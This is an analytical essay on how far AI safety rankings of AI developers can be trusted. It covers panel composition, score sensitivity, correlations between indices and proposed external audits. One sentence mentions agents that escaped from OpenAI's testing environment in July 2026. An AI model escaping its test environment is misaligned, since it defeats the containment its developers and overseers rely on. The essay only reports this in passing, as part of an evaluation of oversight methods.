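Perceptions are more reliable when the organisations differ greatly. The experts were right that petty corruption was common in the eight African countries. In Peru and Ecuador, where researchers measured it in a similar way, only 2% to 6% of people reported it. But the experts had trouble telling whether it was more common in Benin or Burkina Faso. If judgements of AI developers are about as accurate as those of countries, a panel could usually identify a developer that takes far less care than the others, but it would rank two similar companies in the wrong order almost half the time.

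## How much the choice of panel matters in the AI Safety Index

A panel of seven reviewers now produces every grade in the AI Safety Index, so the index's results depend far more on who is asked than those of a survey of thousands do. Reviewers join and leave between editions, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how much of a change in a company's score came from the company and how much from the panel, but they can use the published scores to work out how large the panel's effect could have been.

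### Who grades the companies

The Future of Life Institute says it chooses reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and looks for geographic diversity. The reviewers are volunteers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, invited the first panel. The institute favoured academics and leaders of non-profit organisations to minimise conflicts of interest, according to its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

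| Reviewer | Affiliation | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | University of Montreal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharon Li | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Yes | Yes |
| Tegan Maharaj | HEC Montréal | Yes | Yes |
| Sneha Revanur | Encode, a youth-led advocacy group | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Yes | Yes |
| Yi Zeng | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Yes | Yes |
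| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Yes | No |
| Jessica Newman | University of California, Berkeley | Yes | No |
| Robert Trager | University of Oxford | No | Yes |

Six people served on both panels, and four of them (Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell) had also served on the first panel, in 2024. Of the seven current panellists, five work in North America, one in Britain and one in China. None works in the European Union, although the index now covers Mistral, a French company.

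The conflict-of-interest rule keeps out employees of the companies, but readers cannot tell what other ties it excludes, because the index prints panellists' biographies but not declarations of interests. Trager's biography mentions that he regularly advises industry leaders, and Krueger was a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models. Neither fact is necessarily a conflict.

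### What the change of panel could explain

Reviewers give each company a letter grade in a domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages them, and then averages the six domain scores. These are the overall scores for the last three editions, from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 scorecard and the two that followed:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
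|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Suppose that between winter 2025 and summer 2026 no company changed its conduct and the six continuing reviewers repeated their grades. Let S be their average grade for a company, L the average from the two reviewers who left, and J the grade from the one who joined. If everyone graded every domain, the company's score would still have changed by

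change due to the panel = (J − S) / 7 − (L − S) / 4

One of the seven reviewers on the new panel is a newcomer, and two of the eight on the old panel have left. If the newcomer graded a company one full grade below the continuing reviewers, and the two who left had graded it one full grade above them, the change of panel alone would have lowered the company's score by 0.39 of a grade.

Meta's rise of 0.22 could therefore come entirely from the change of panel. This would happen if the two reviewers who left had graded Meta about 0.9 of a grade lower than those who stayed, and the newcomer agreed with those who stayed.

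The same explanation does not work for xAI, which fell by 0.52. Even if the newcomer gave xAI an F in every domain, the other six reviewers must have averaged 0.76 to produce its score of 0.65. If those six gave the same grades in winter, the two who left must have averaged 2.4, which is above a C+, while their colleagues averaged between a D− and a D. The calculation for DeepSeek gives almost the same result. At least part of both falls must come from changes in the companies, changes in the evidence or stricter grading by the reviewers who stayed. The evidence did change, as the institute added two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use.

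### How much one reviewer can move

The effect of one reviewer on a company's overall score depends on how many people graded each domain:

change in overall score = 1/6 × sum over domains of (change in the reviewer's grade / number of graders in that domain)

| Graders in each domain | Effect of one full grade in all six domains | Effect of one full grade in one domain | Change needed in every domain to close a gap of 0.38 |
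|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 2.7 grades |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.9 grades |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.5 grades |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 1.1 grades |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. With seven graders in each domain, one reviewer could close that gap only by raising OpenAI 2.7 grades relative to Anthropic in every domain. Two reviewers could close it if each lowered Anthropic and raised OpenAI by a full grade. Anthropic's first place is therefore fairly safe from a change of any one reviewer, but not from a change of several reviewers with similar opinions.

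Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, which is effectively a tie. If one of seven reviewers had given Z.ai an F instead of a D− in one domain, its score would have fallen by about 0.017, probably enough to reverse the order.

In winter 2025, five companies, from xAI in fourth place to Alibaba Cloud in eighth, scored within 0.19 of each other. That edition had eight reviewers, so a full-grade change by one of them moved a company's score by 0.125. If one reviewer had graded xAI a full grade lower and Alibaba Cloud a full grade higher, Alibaba Cloud would have ranked above xAI. Meta and xAI were only 0.07 apart in that edition, so the changes in their scores are more informative than their changes in rank in summer 2026.

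One reviewer can also change a company's letter grade. A company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches, so OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. One reviewer grading OpenAI one step lower in four domains would account for that drop. (The text of the summer 2026 report still gives it a C+.) xAI missed a D− by 0.05, so the finding that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, could also depend on one reviewer.

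These figures assume that every reviewer grades every domain, but not all do. The Future of Life Institute required at least three graders for each domain in winter 2025. Its summer 2026 report gives no minimum and publishes only letter grades for the domains, whereas the winter report also included scores to two decimal places.

The decimals in the winter scores are clues to how many graders scored each domain. Each letter grade is worth a number with one decimal place, so a domain score is a one-decimal total divided by the number of graders. Three graders can produce only 30 of every 100 two-decimal scores, yet all eight Current Harms scores are among them (Anthropic's 2.43, for example, is 7.3 / 3). Six or seven graders would also fit, but they allow so many more scores that three is much more likely. The Existential Safety scores fit only six graders. The number is harder to infer for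 the other four domains, though most of their scores fit four or five.

If the six domains had three, six, four, four, five and five reviewers respectively, a reviewer who graded every domain and changed one company's grade by a full grade in each would have moved its overall score by 0.23, almost twice as much as on a full panel of eight. A reviewer who graded only Current Harms would have determined a third of that domain's score and a small part of the total.

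### What shared views would add

The calculations so far change one or two reviewers at a time. They don't measure the effect of opinions that most of the panel shares, because those opinions stay in the average whoever leaves.

If each expert's estimate of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI typically differed from the field's average by half a grade, the average of seven reviewers with independent views would typically miss the field's average by 0.19, half of Anthropic's lead in the index. If their views correlated at 0.5, the typical miss would be 0.38, the whole lead. Nobody outside the institute knows the real correlation. It is probably well above zero, because one organisation chose all seven reviewers, most of them are academics in the same few fields, and they all read the same file.

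### The criticism that the panel shares the institute's concerns

Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI, among them Russell, Krueger and Maharaj. On the institute's page for the index, Krueger calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

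Concern about AI risk does not make the reviewers bad judges, and leaders at some of the companies they grade share it. Russell, Li and Krueger all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 2023 declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So did Anthropic's president, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and a co-founder of xAI. The reviewers and these executives disagree less about whether the risk exists than about what companies should do about it.

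A worried panel could lower every company's grade without changing their order. The most obvious place to look for this is the Existential Safety domain, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute published numerical scores for each domain in winter 2025, so the overall scores can be recalculated without this one. Leaving it out raises every company's score by between 0.15 and 0.29 and keeps all eight in the same order. Through this domain, the panel's views on existential risk lowered the grades but did not decide the ranking.

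The result is different for Information Sharing. Without that domain, Meta would have ranked fourth instead of sixth in winter 2025, scoring 1.15 to xAI's 0.97 and Z.ai's 0.96. Reviewers marked Meta down there because its leaders had dismissed existential risks and the company had lobbied against AI safety laws. How much these facts should count depends on what a reviewer thinks of the laws. The institute itself campaigns on the subject, and in February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI rules.

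### The superintelligence statement

One of the ten Information Sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025. The letter calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

The Future of Life Institute launched the statement, which it describes as "issued by FLI" in its winter 2025 report and as "our Statement on Superintelligence" in its newsletter. The indicator's entry in the summer 2026 grading sheets describes an open letter endorsed by a broad coalition but doesn't mention who launched it. Russell signed the letter, and *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the institute, quotes him defending it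 as "a proposal to require adequate safety measures". The institute is therefore grading companies on whether they support its own campaign, and at least one of the graders publicly supports that campaign.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai's chief executive has signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed, but none of their leaders have. Nobody from the other five companies has signed.

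The indicator has some merit, since a public commitment to restraint may help predict how a company will behave. But a careful developer could still oppose a ban, and a company could sign without changing its behaviour. A fairer indicator would measure whether a company has published the conditions under which it would stop development, regardless of who drafted them.

The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so outsiders don't know how much the indicator counted. If a reviewer gave all ten indicators equal weight, moving from an F to an A on this one would raise the domain grade by 0.4 points and the overall grade by 0.07. That overall difference is small compared with Anthropic's lead but large compared with Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, which has not endorsed the statement.

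### Companies as respondents

Another indicator in the same domain records whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire. The companies are therefore respondents too, and their non-response affects the scores through both this indicator and the amount of evidence in the file.

| Edition | Companies that answered | Companies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta (pointed to public sources), OpenAI (declined) |
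| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

In each of the last two editions, the five companies that answered took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to scores, this would happen by chance about once in 56 times with eight companies and once in 126 times with nine. The pattern is recent. Anthropic came first in summer 2025, although the Future of Life Institute's list of responses for that edition shows that it did not answer.

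Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer the questionnaire. Answering may also raise a company's grades, because it gives reviewers more evidence to credit. In winter 2025, Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy, yet it received the highest assessment for governance quality based on what it disclosed in the questionnaire. Companies that publish little gain the most from answering, since the questionnaire may be the only source on their internal rules.

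xAI's grades show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. In winter 2025 the company described in its questionnaire answers who oversaw whistleblowing and how it protected staff, and it received a D for Governance and Accountability. In summer 2026 it did not answer the questionnaire and received an F, though its rules may not have changed. But Z.ai answered both times and also fell from a D to an F, so the panel may have become stricter about governance.

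Tegmark told Axios that participation by more than half the companies "shows that they care". Companies also have an incentive to take part because participation earns marks. The first edition handled this more openly. Companies that did not engage lost one grade step in the transparency domain, and reviewers were told about the deduction and advised not to count participation again. Now each reviewer decides how much weight to give participation. Readers could remove a fixed, published deduction from the score, but they can't do that with a discretionary one.

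### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in summer 2026, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and it argues that the businesses using a model should decide how to adapt it and which safety controls to add.

Some of the indicators fit open-weight models badly. One in Current Harms covers whether a provider prevents customers from disabling a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new data). A company that releases its weights can hardly do that, and the first panel criticised Meta's release of its weights for this reason. But in Existential Safety, the institute has counted releasing weights as support for outside safety research, though two reviewers in winter 2025 questioned whether it does more harm than good.

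The fine-tuning indicator alone cannot explain Mistral's place. If the nine indicators in Current Harms have equal weight, raising Mistral's fine-tuning grade from F to A would add 0.07 to its overall score of 0.33, leaving it behind DeepSeek's 0.47. If the objection also covers the four safety benchmarks, on the argument that a customer would add controls that the tests leave out, raising all five grades from F to A would add at most 0.37. Mistral would then reach at most 0.70, slightly ahead of xAI.

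That is a generous allowance, and the objection does not apply to Mistral's other failings. Mistral has published no safety framework, although at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul it committed to producing one. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release model weights, and all three scored higher.

### The institute's safeguards

The institute answers some of the criticism by naming its reviewers, asking them to grade against absolute standards, publishing the evidence and explaining Chinese regulation to the panel.

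Naming the reviewers allows readers to judge the panel as a whole, as Axios did. It does not reveal who gave which grade.

Under absolute standards, a company's grade does not depend on how bad its competitors are, but the panel's outlook still affects it because reviewers have to decide how much safety is enough. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes Russell asking for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. A reviewer who applied that standard would fail every company in Existential Safety, while one who expected only ordinary corporate planning might not.

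Publishing the evidence is the strongest safeguard because critics can grade it themselves, although the institute's staff still choose what to include.

The explanation of Chinese regulation first appeared in winter 2025, when Zeng and Li also joined the panel. The Chinese companies' scores rose sharply in that edition, with Z.ai going from 0.62 to 1.12 and DeepSeek from 0.37 to 1.02. If all eight reviewers graded every domain and the other six repeated the summer average, Zeng and Li would both have had to give DeepSeek almost a B to produce its new score. Most of the rise probably came from something else, such as the added material, new indicators or better conduct. By summer 2026 DeepSeek had fallen to 0.47, with the same explanation in the file and both reviewers still on the panel.

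### Tests that would settle the matter

The institute could answer many of these questions with the grades it already has. It could recalculate the ranking leaving out one reviewer at a time and publish each company's highest and lowest place. It could also compare the two editions using only the six reviewers who graded both, so that the change of panel would not affect the comparison.

Publishing those six reviewers' average would break confidentiality, however, because anyone could work out the newcomer's grade:

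newcomer's grade = 7 × panel average − 6 × continuing reviewers' average

The institute could avoid this by publishing only the direction of each change, or by releasing all the grades without the reviewers' names. An anonymous table would still show how closely the reviewers agree and whether the same reviewer is generous to the same company in every domain.

Anonymised grades would not reveal a view that all seven reviewers share. To detect one, the institute would need a second panel with a different outlook to grade the same evidence. That panel could include machine-learning researchers who are less worried about catastrophe, people who work on open-weight models, and experts based in the European Union. If the institute published the two panels' averages separately, readers could choose how to weight them.

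The second panel would have to be large. If reviewers' overall scores for a company typically vary by half a grade, two panels of seven chosen in the same way would typically differ by 0.27 of a grade. Only a difference of more than about 0.5 would then be good evidence that the choice of panel matters. With 30 people on each panel, a difference of about 0.25 would be enough.

The institute could test for a halo effect by showing experts only a single indicator's entry, with the names of the company and its products removed. Hiding names in a complete file would do little. For each indicator, the institute could shuffle the nine entries and have half of a large group grade them without names and the other half with names. The first half would also guess which company each entry describes, and the entries they could not identify would give the cleanest comparison. Where an entry refers to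 national laws, reviewers would still know the company's country, so the test would be less useful for detecting bias for or against Chinese companies than bias towards particular firms.

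## How far different rankings of AI developers agree

No second panel has graded the evidence used for the AI Safety Index, so the best available check is to compare the index with other rankings of the same companies. Those rankings use different judges, evidence and rules, and any of the three could explain a disagreement.

### Who scores, on what evidence and by what rule

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, has rated AI developers' risk management since 2024, when Chow's *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (2024) reported its first results. Those ratings used a scale from 0 to 5, and according to SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, every company was far below the "strong" band above 4. SaferAI's staff drew on all the documents each company had published, including research papers.

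By the July 2025 edition, covered in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI was reading only the companies' safety frameworks and scoring them from 0% to 100%. It narrowed the evidence partly because large companies publish more, which could have biased the ratings in their favour. The paper by Stelling and colleagues, which has 65 criteria, is SaferAI's own account of this method, so the ratings and the paper count as one source. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored the fourth, and two more checked the results. The four groups have equal weight, and a firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

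The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. For its third and latest edition, a team from Stanford and other American universities contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals the sources of its training data (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

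Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports for the Stanford CRFM team, according to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The team compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, using AI agents to search and people to review what the agents found.

The oldest of these exercises dates from October 2023, when the UK government published 42 recommended safety practices and six companies released their safety policies on the same day. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the policies with the practices. Fifteen researchers, including all nine authors, gave 2 points if a policy met a practice, 1 if it might and 0 if it did not. At least two people assigned and checked each score. Anthropic scored 82% of the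 84 possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft both 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

One point is worth 1.2%, so OpenAI would have tied with Google DeepMind if one reader had changed one "maybe" to a "yes". All six companies met the practice of conducting safety research, so it did not affect the ranking. The researchers thought the government might have worded this practice too broadly.

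### The orders side by side

Only five companies appear in all three current rankings. Stelling and colleagues cover only companies that had published a framework, which excludes Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Wan and colleagues list companies in groups, apparently from highest score to lowest, and the last column below follows their list.

| Company | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Stelling and colleagues | Transparency index, 2025 |
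|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the transparency index) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For the five companies, the AI Safety Index's ranking differs from that of Stelling and colleagues only in the positions of Google DeepMind and Meta, each by one place. The sum of d² is therefore 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The table below gives the same calculation for each pair of rankings, first for the five companies and then for every company that both rankings include.

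| Rankings compared | Companies | Sum of d² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and Stelling and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| AI Safety Index and transparency index | 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Stelling and colleagues and transparency index | 5 | 6 | 0.70 |
| AI Safety Index and transparency index | 8 | 18 | 0.79 |
| Stelling and colleagues and transparency index | 6 | 16 | 0.54 |

These high correlations are weak evidence of agreement because they cover only five companies. Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways, and 5 of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.9 with any given ranking, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high about once in 24 tries. It would produce 0.7 or more about once in nine tries.

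The correlations are also very sensitive to small differences in score. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Swapping those two scores would raise the correlation with the transparency index from 0.7 to 0.9. The correlations depend on the date of the evidence too. The transparency index covers models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, while the summer 2026 AI Safety Index uses evidence up to June 2026. In the winter 2025 edition, xAI was narrowly ahead of Meta. Using that edition lowers the AI Safety Index's correlation with Stelling and colleagues' scores to 0.7 and with the transparency index to 0.8.

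The comparison of eight companies is more informative because it includes some that score badly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take the top three places in both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index, but the correlation between the two rankings among the other five companies is only 0.2. The AI Safety Index ranks xAI sixth and DeepSeek seventh, while the transparency index ranks DeepSeek fourth and xAI last.

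### Rankings that share evidence

Agreement between rankings is less informative when they use the same material. The Safety Frameworks domain of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators, and SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind its own ratings. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, without using SaferAI's scores.

The correlation would still be 0.9 if the index used nothing from SaferAI. Without the Safety Frameworks domain, the five companies would be in the same order, with OpenAI at about 2.2 and Google DeepMind at about 2.0.

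The rankings are also linked by people and organisations. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the researchers behind the 2023 exercise, also runs AI Lab Watch, a website that scores developers. The index's Existential Safety domain uses that site's list of safety research. The Stanford centre that publishes the transparency index also runs two of the safety benchmarks in Current Harms, although the institute does not use the centre's transparency scores. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its safety framework, then ranked it third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and it does not affect the correlations because G42 is not in the other current rankings.

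The most important source the rankings share is the companies' own publications. A false statement in a model card could raise a company's score in both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index, and comparing the two scores would not reveal the error.

### Three reasons why rankings disagree

Investors face a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings of six prominent agencies, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global. They sorted the agencies' methods into a common set of categories and divided the disagreement into three parts: scope (which qualities an agency includes), measurement (how it assesses each one) and weight (how much each one counts towards the total).

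An invented example shows how such a split works. Two rankings score the same company out of 100:

| Quality | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 60 (weight 50%) | 40 (weight 20%) |
| Testing | 40 (weight 50%) | 30 (weight 30%) |
| Public statements | Not covered | 14 (weight 50%) |
| Total | 50 | 24 |

The totals differ by 26 points. Dropping public statements from the second ranking raises its total to 34, so scope accounts for 10 points. Giving the two remaining qualities equal weight raises it to 35, so weight accounts for 1. The other 15 points are measurement, because the two rankings now cover the same qualities with the same weights and still disagree. (Taking the steps in another order would change the shares slightly.)

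Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement between the ESG agencies to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. They also found a rater effect, similar to the halo effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influences the scores it gives that company in particular categories.

Nobody can calculate the same percentages for the AI rankings from published data, because the summer 2026 AI Safety Index gives only letter grades for its domains. Differences in scope probably account for a larger share of the disagreement than they do for ESG ratings. The ESG agencies all try to rate the same broad quality, while SaferAI scores promises, the transparency index scores disclosure, and the AI Safety Index covers both along with benchmark results and lobbying.

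The AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind 0.69 of a grade ahead of Meta, but in Safety Frameworks, the only domain that corresponds to SaferAI's ratings, it received a C and Meta a C−. Most of Google DeepMind's lead therefore comes from areas that SaferAI does not score. AI Lab Watch, which also covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope and argue that the rankings complement rather than contradict one another.

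Some of the remaining disagreement could be due to measurement. The institute's reviewers and SaferAI's staff judged frameworks on the same set of indicators but ranked the two companies in a different order. However, both companies published new frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI's assessment, so the two groups were reading different documents.

The weights given to different criteria affect a ranking mainly when total scores are close. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on risk treatment, the part of a framework that describes safeguards (27% against 20%), but lower on average across the other three parts. If SaferAI had given risk treatment a third of the total weight instead of a quarter, and split the rest equally, Google DeepMind would have finished just ahead of Meta.

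A common standard would remove much of this disagreement, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose one for ESG ratings. They argue that it would lock in an imperfect measure, make ratings easier for companies to manipulate and discourage better methods. The same objections seem to apply to AI rankings, whose makers are still changing their indicators. Publishing each ranking's scores item by item would be more useful, because readers could see which of the three causes produced the disagreement.

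### Whether the transparency index favours hosted services

In 2023 EleutherAI, a research group that releases open AI models, published a criticism of the first transparency index. The group argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, which puts freely downloadable research models at a disadvantage. Its main example was BLOOM-Z, a model from an international research collaboration. The writers were not neutral, because they had worked on that project or belonged to institutions that took part.

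Some indicators make sense only if the developer runs the model as a service, such as those on how a company justifies blocking a user and what share of its applications falls in each sector of the economy. The developer of a model that anyone can download does not have this information and could collect it only by monitoring users. EleutherAI counted more than ten indicators that did not apply to BLOOM-Z, and at least seven points that BLOOM-Z did not receive even though its licence covered the matter. It rescored BLOOM-Z at 85%, while the highest score the index had published for any company was 54.

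EleutherAI also objected that GPT-4 scored 48%, including half the points on basic facts and methods, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. By EleutherAI's count, releasing a model's weights and training data was worth only 3 points out of 100.

The index's makers replied in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes. They listed six indicators on which releasing weights earns points, and said a developer could also score on the user-data indicators by stating that it does not store or sell such data. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4 had earned five of the six points although its weights were not released, and that researchers should not have to deny everything a critic might ask about. It admitted that an earlier version of its post had overlooked the one point that only open models received.

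The later results fit both views. In 2025, the five developers with open flagship models averaged about 50 and the other eight about 35, so the index does not put open developers last. EleutherAI could still argue, as it did in 2023, that open developers do well in spite of the index. Scores also vary widely within the open group, where IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

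The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. They may actually be more transparent because business customers demand more information, or the indicators may favour companies that already write documents for customers. The scores don't show which explanation is correct. EleutherAI was right that some indicators did not apply to research models, and marking them "not applicable" would have been fairer than scoring them as failures.

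### Why scoring documents rewards writing them

All these rankings rely at least partly on what companies write about themselves. Suppose a company follows a share p of the practices on a checklist and writes down a share d of those. It also promises a share f of the practices it does not follow. Someone who scores only its documents will give it

score = p × d + (1 − p) × f

A company can rank above another that follows twice as many of the practices. A company that follows 60% of them, documents half of those and promises nothing else scores 30%. One that follows only 30%, documents them all and promises to adopt a fifth of the rest scores 44%.

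In the 2023 exercise, some scores depended on what companies wrote. Anthropic lost points on auditing training data because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about user data. Amazon, whose policy was short, lost points partly for not mentioning model cards.

For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies submitted reports that could include facts they had never published. The average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This told the public more, but a company could raise its score without changing how it built its models. In 2025 the average fell to 41. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the team had made several indicators stricter, which explains part of the fall. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing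 the energy and computing power it used for training.

Companies that take part in the scoring tend to score higher. The three highest scores in 2025 went to companies that wrote their own reports, and the three lowest went to companies whose reports the team compiled. Anthropic is an exception because it came fourth without writing its own report. As with the AI Safety Index's questionnaire, the pattern does not show whether taking part raises the score.

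A company could also raise its score by copying other companies' answers. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best passage from any company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies between them earned points on 82 of the 100 indicators in the first transparency index, and EleutherAI warned that anyone could aim for 82 by copying. It thought this favoured large companies that can hire people to write documentation.

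California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own written framework. This makes empty promises more costly, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones, so it makes sense for SaferAI to score "may" below "will".

A weak commitment can also score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn credit for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. They cite xAI, whose draft framework included specific limits on capability that the final version omitted. By the time the final version came out, the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack tests. To notice this, a reader would have had to compare both versions with the test results.

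### What outside auditors could add

Auditors could check whether a company does what its documents describe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent experts secure access to information that developers do not publish, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. Some of the people who score AI developers are among the paper's many authors, including Rishi Bommasani of the transparency index, Robert Trager of the AI Safety Index panel and two SaferAI staff members.

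The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

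Even a level 2 audit could cover things that outside reviewers cannot grade, such as how well a company protects its model weights. It could also cover models that a company uses only internally. For example, the agents that escaped from OpenAI's testing environment in July 2026 were not a public product.

Some outside auditing may start soon. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed with the Trump administration on 3 December 2026 to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by then.

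Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord behind these dates is nonbinding. An auditor who monitors "model safety" might also do much less than Brundage and colleagues have in mind, since they argue that testing models in isolation misses risks from a company's security and decision-making. Reuters' account mentions no common standard for the auditors and no duty to publish their findings.

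The agreement covers all five companies that appear in the three current rankings, but not the four non-US companies in the AI Safety Index.

### What audits would still not show

Audits would not necessarily produce a better ranking. If each company hires its own auditor, a poor result could mean that the company is careless or that its auditor is strict. The same problem arises when experts each rate only their own country. It would help if every auditor also examined one other company, or if they all examined the same invented one. Auditors who depend on the companies for their fees may also be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, and want researchers to explore other ways of paying them.

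Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They suggest attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when the conditions no longer hold. A ranking published twice a year could easily include lapsed findings.

An auditor can report that a company follows its policy, but that doesn't show the policy is enough. Some risks, such as losing control of a highly capable system, have never materialised, so there is no accident record to show which precautions work. Experts would still have to judge whether the policy is enough, and they would disagree for the same reasons they do now. Fear and loyalty could also distort interviews with staff, as they distort surveys.

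Finally, five audited companies would be too few to show that a ranking is valid. Checking individual commitments would provide more data. If auditors find that a company keeps 32 of the 40 checkable commitments in its framework, its rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Two companies with 40 commitments each would have to differ by about 18 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. This precision would be enough to identify a company that regularly breaks its commitments, but not to separate two that mostly keep them.
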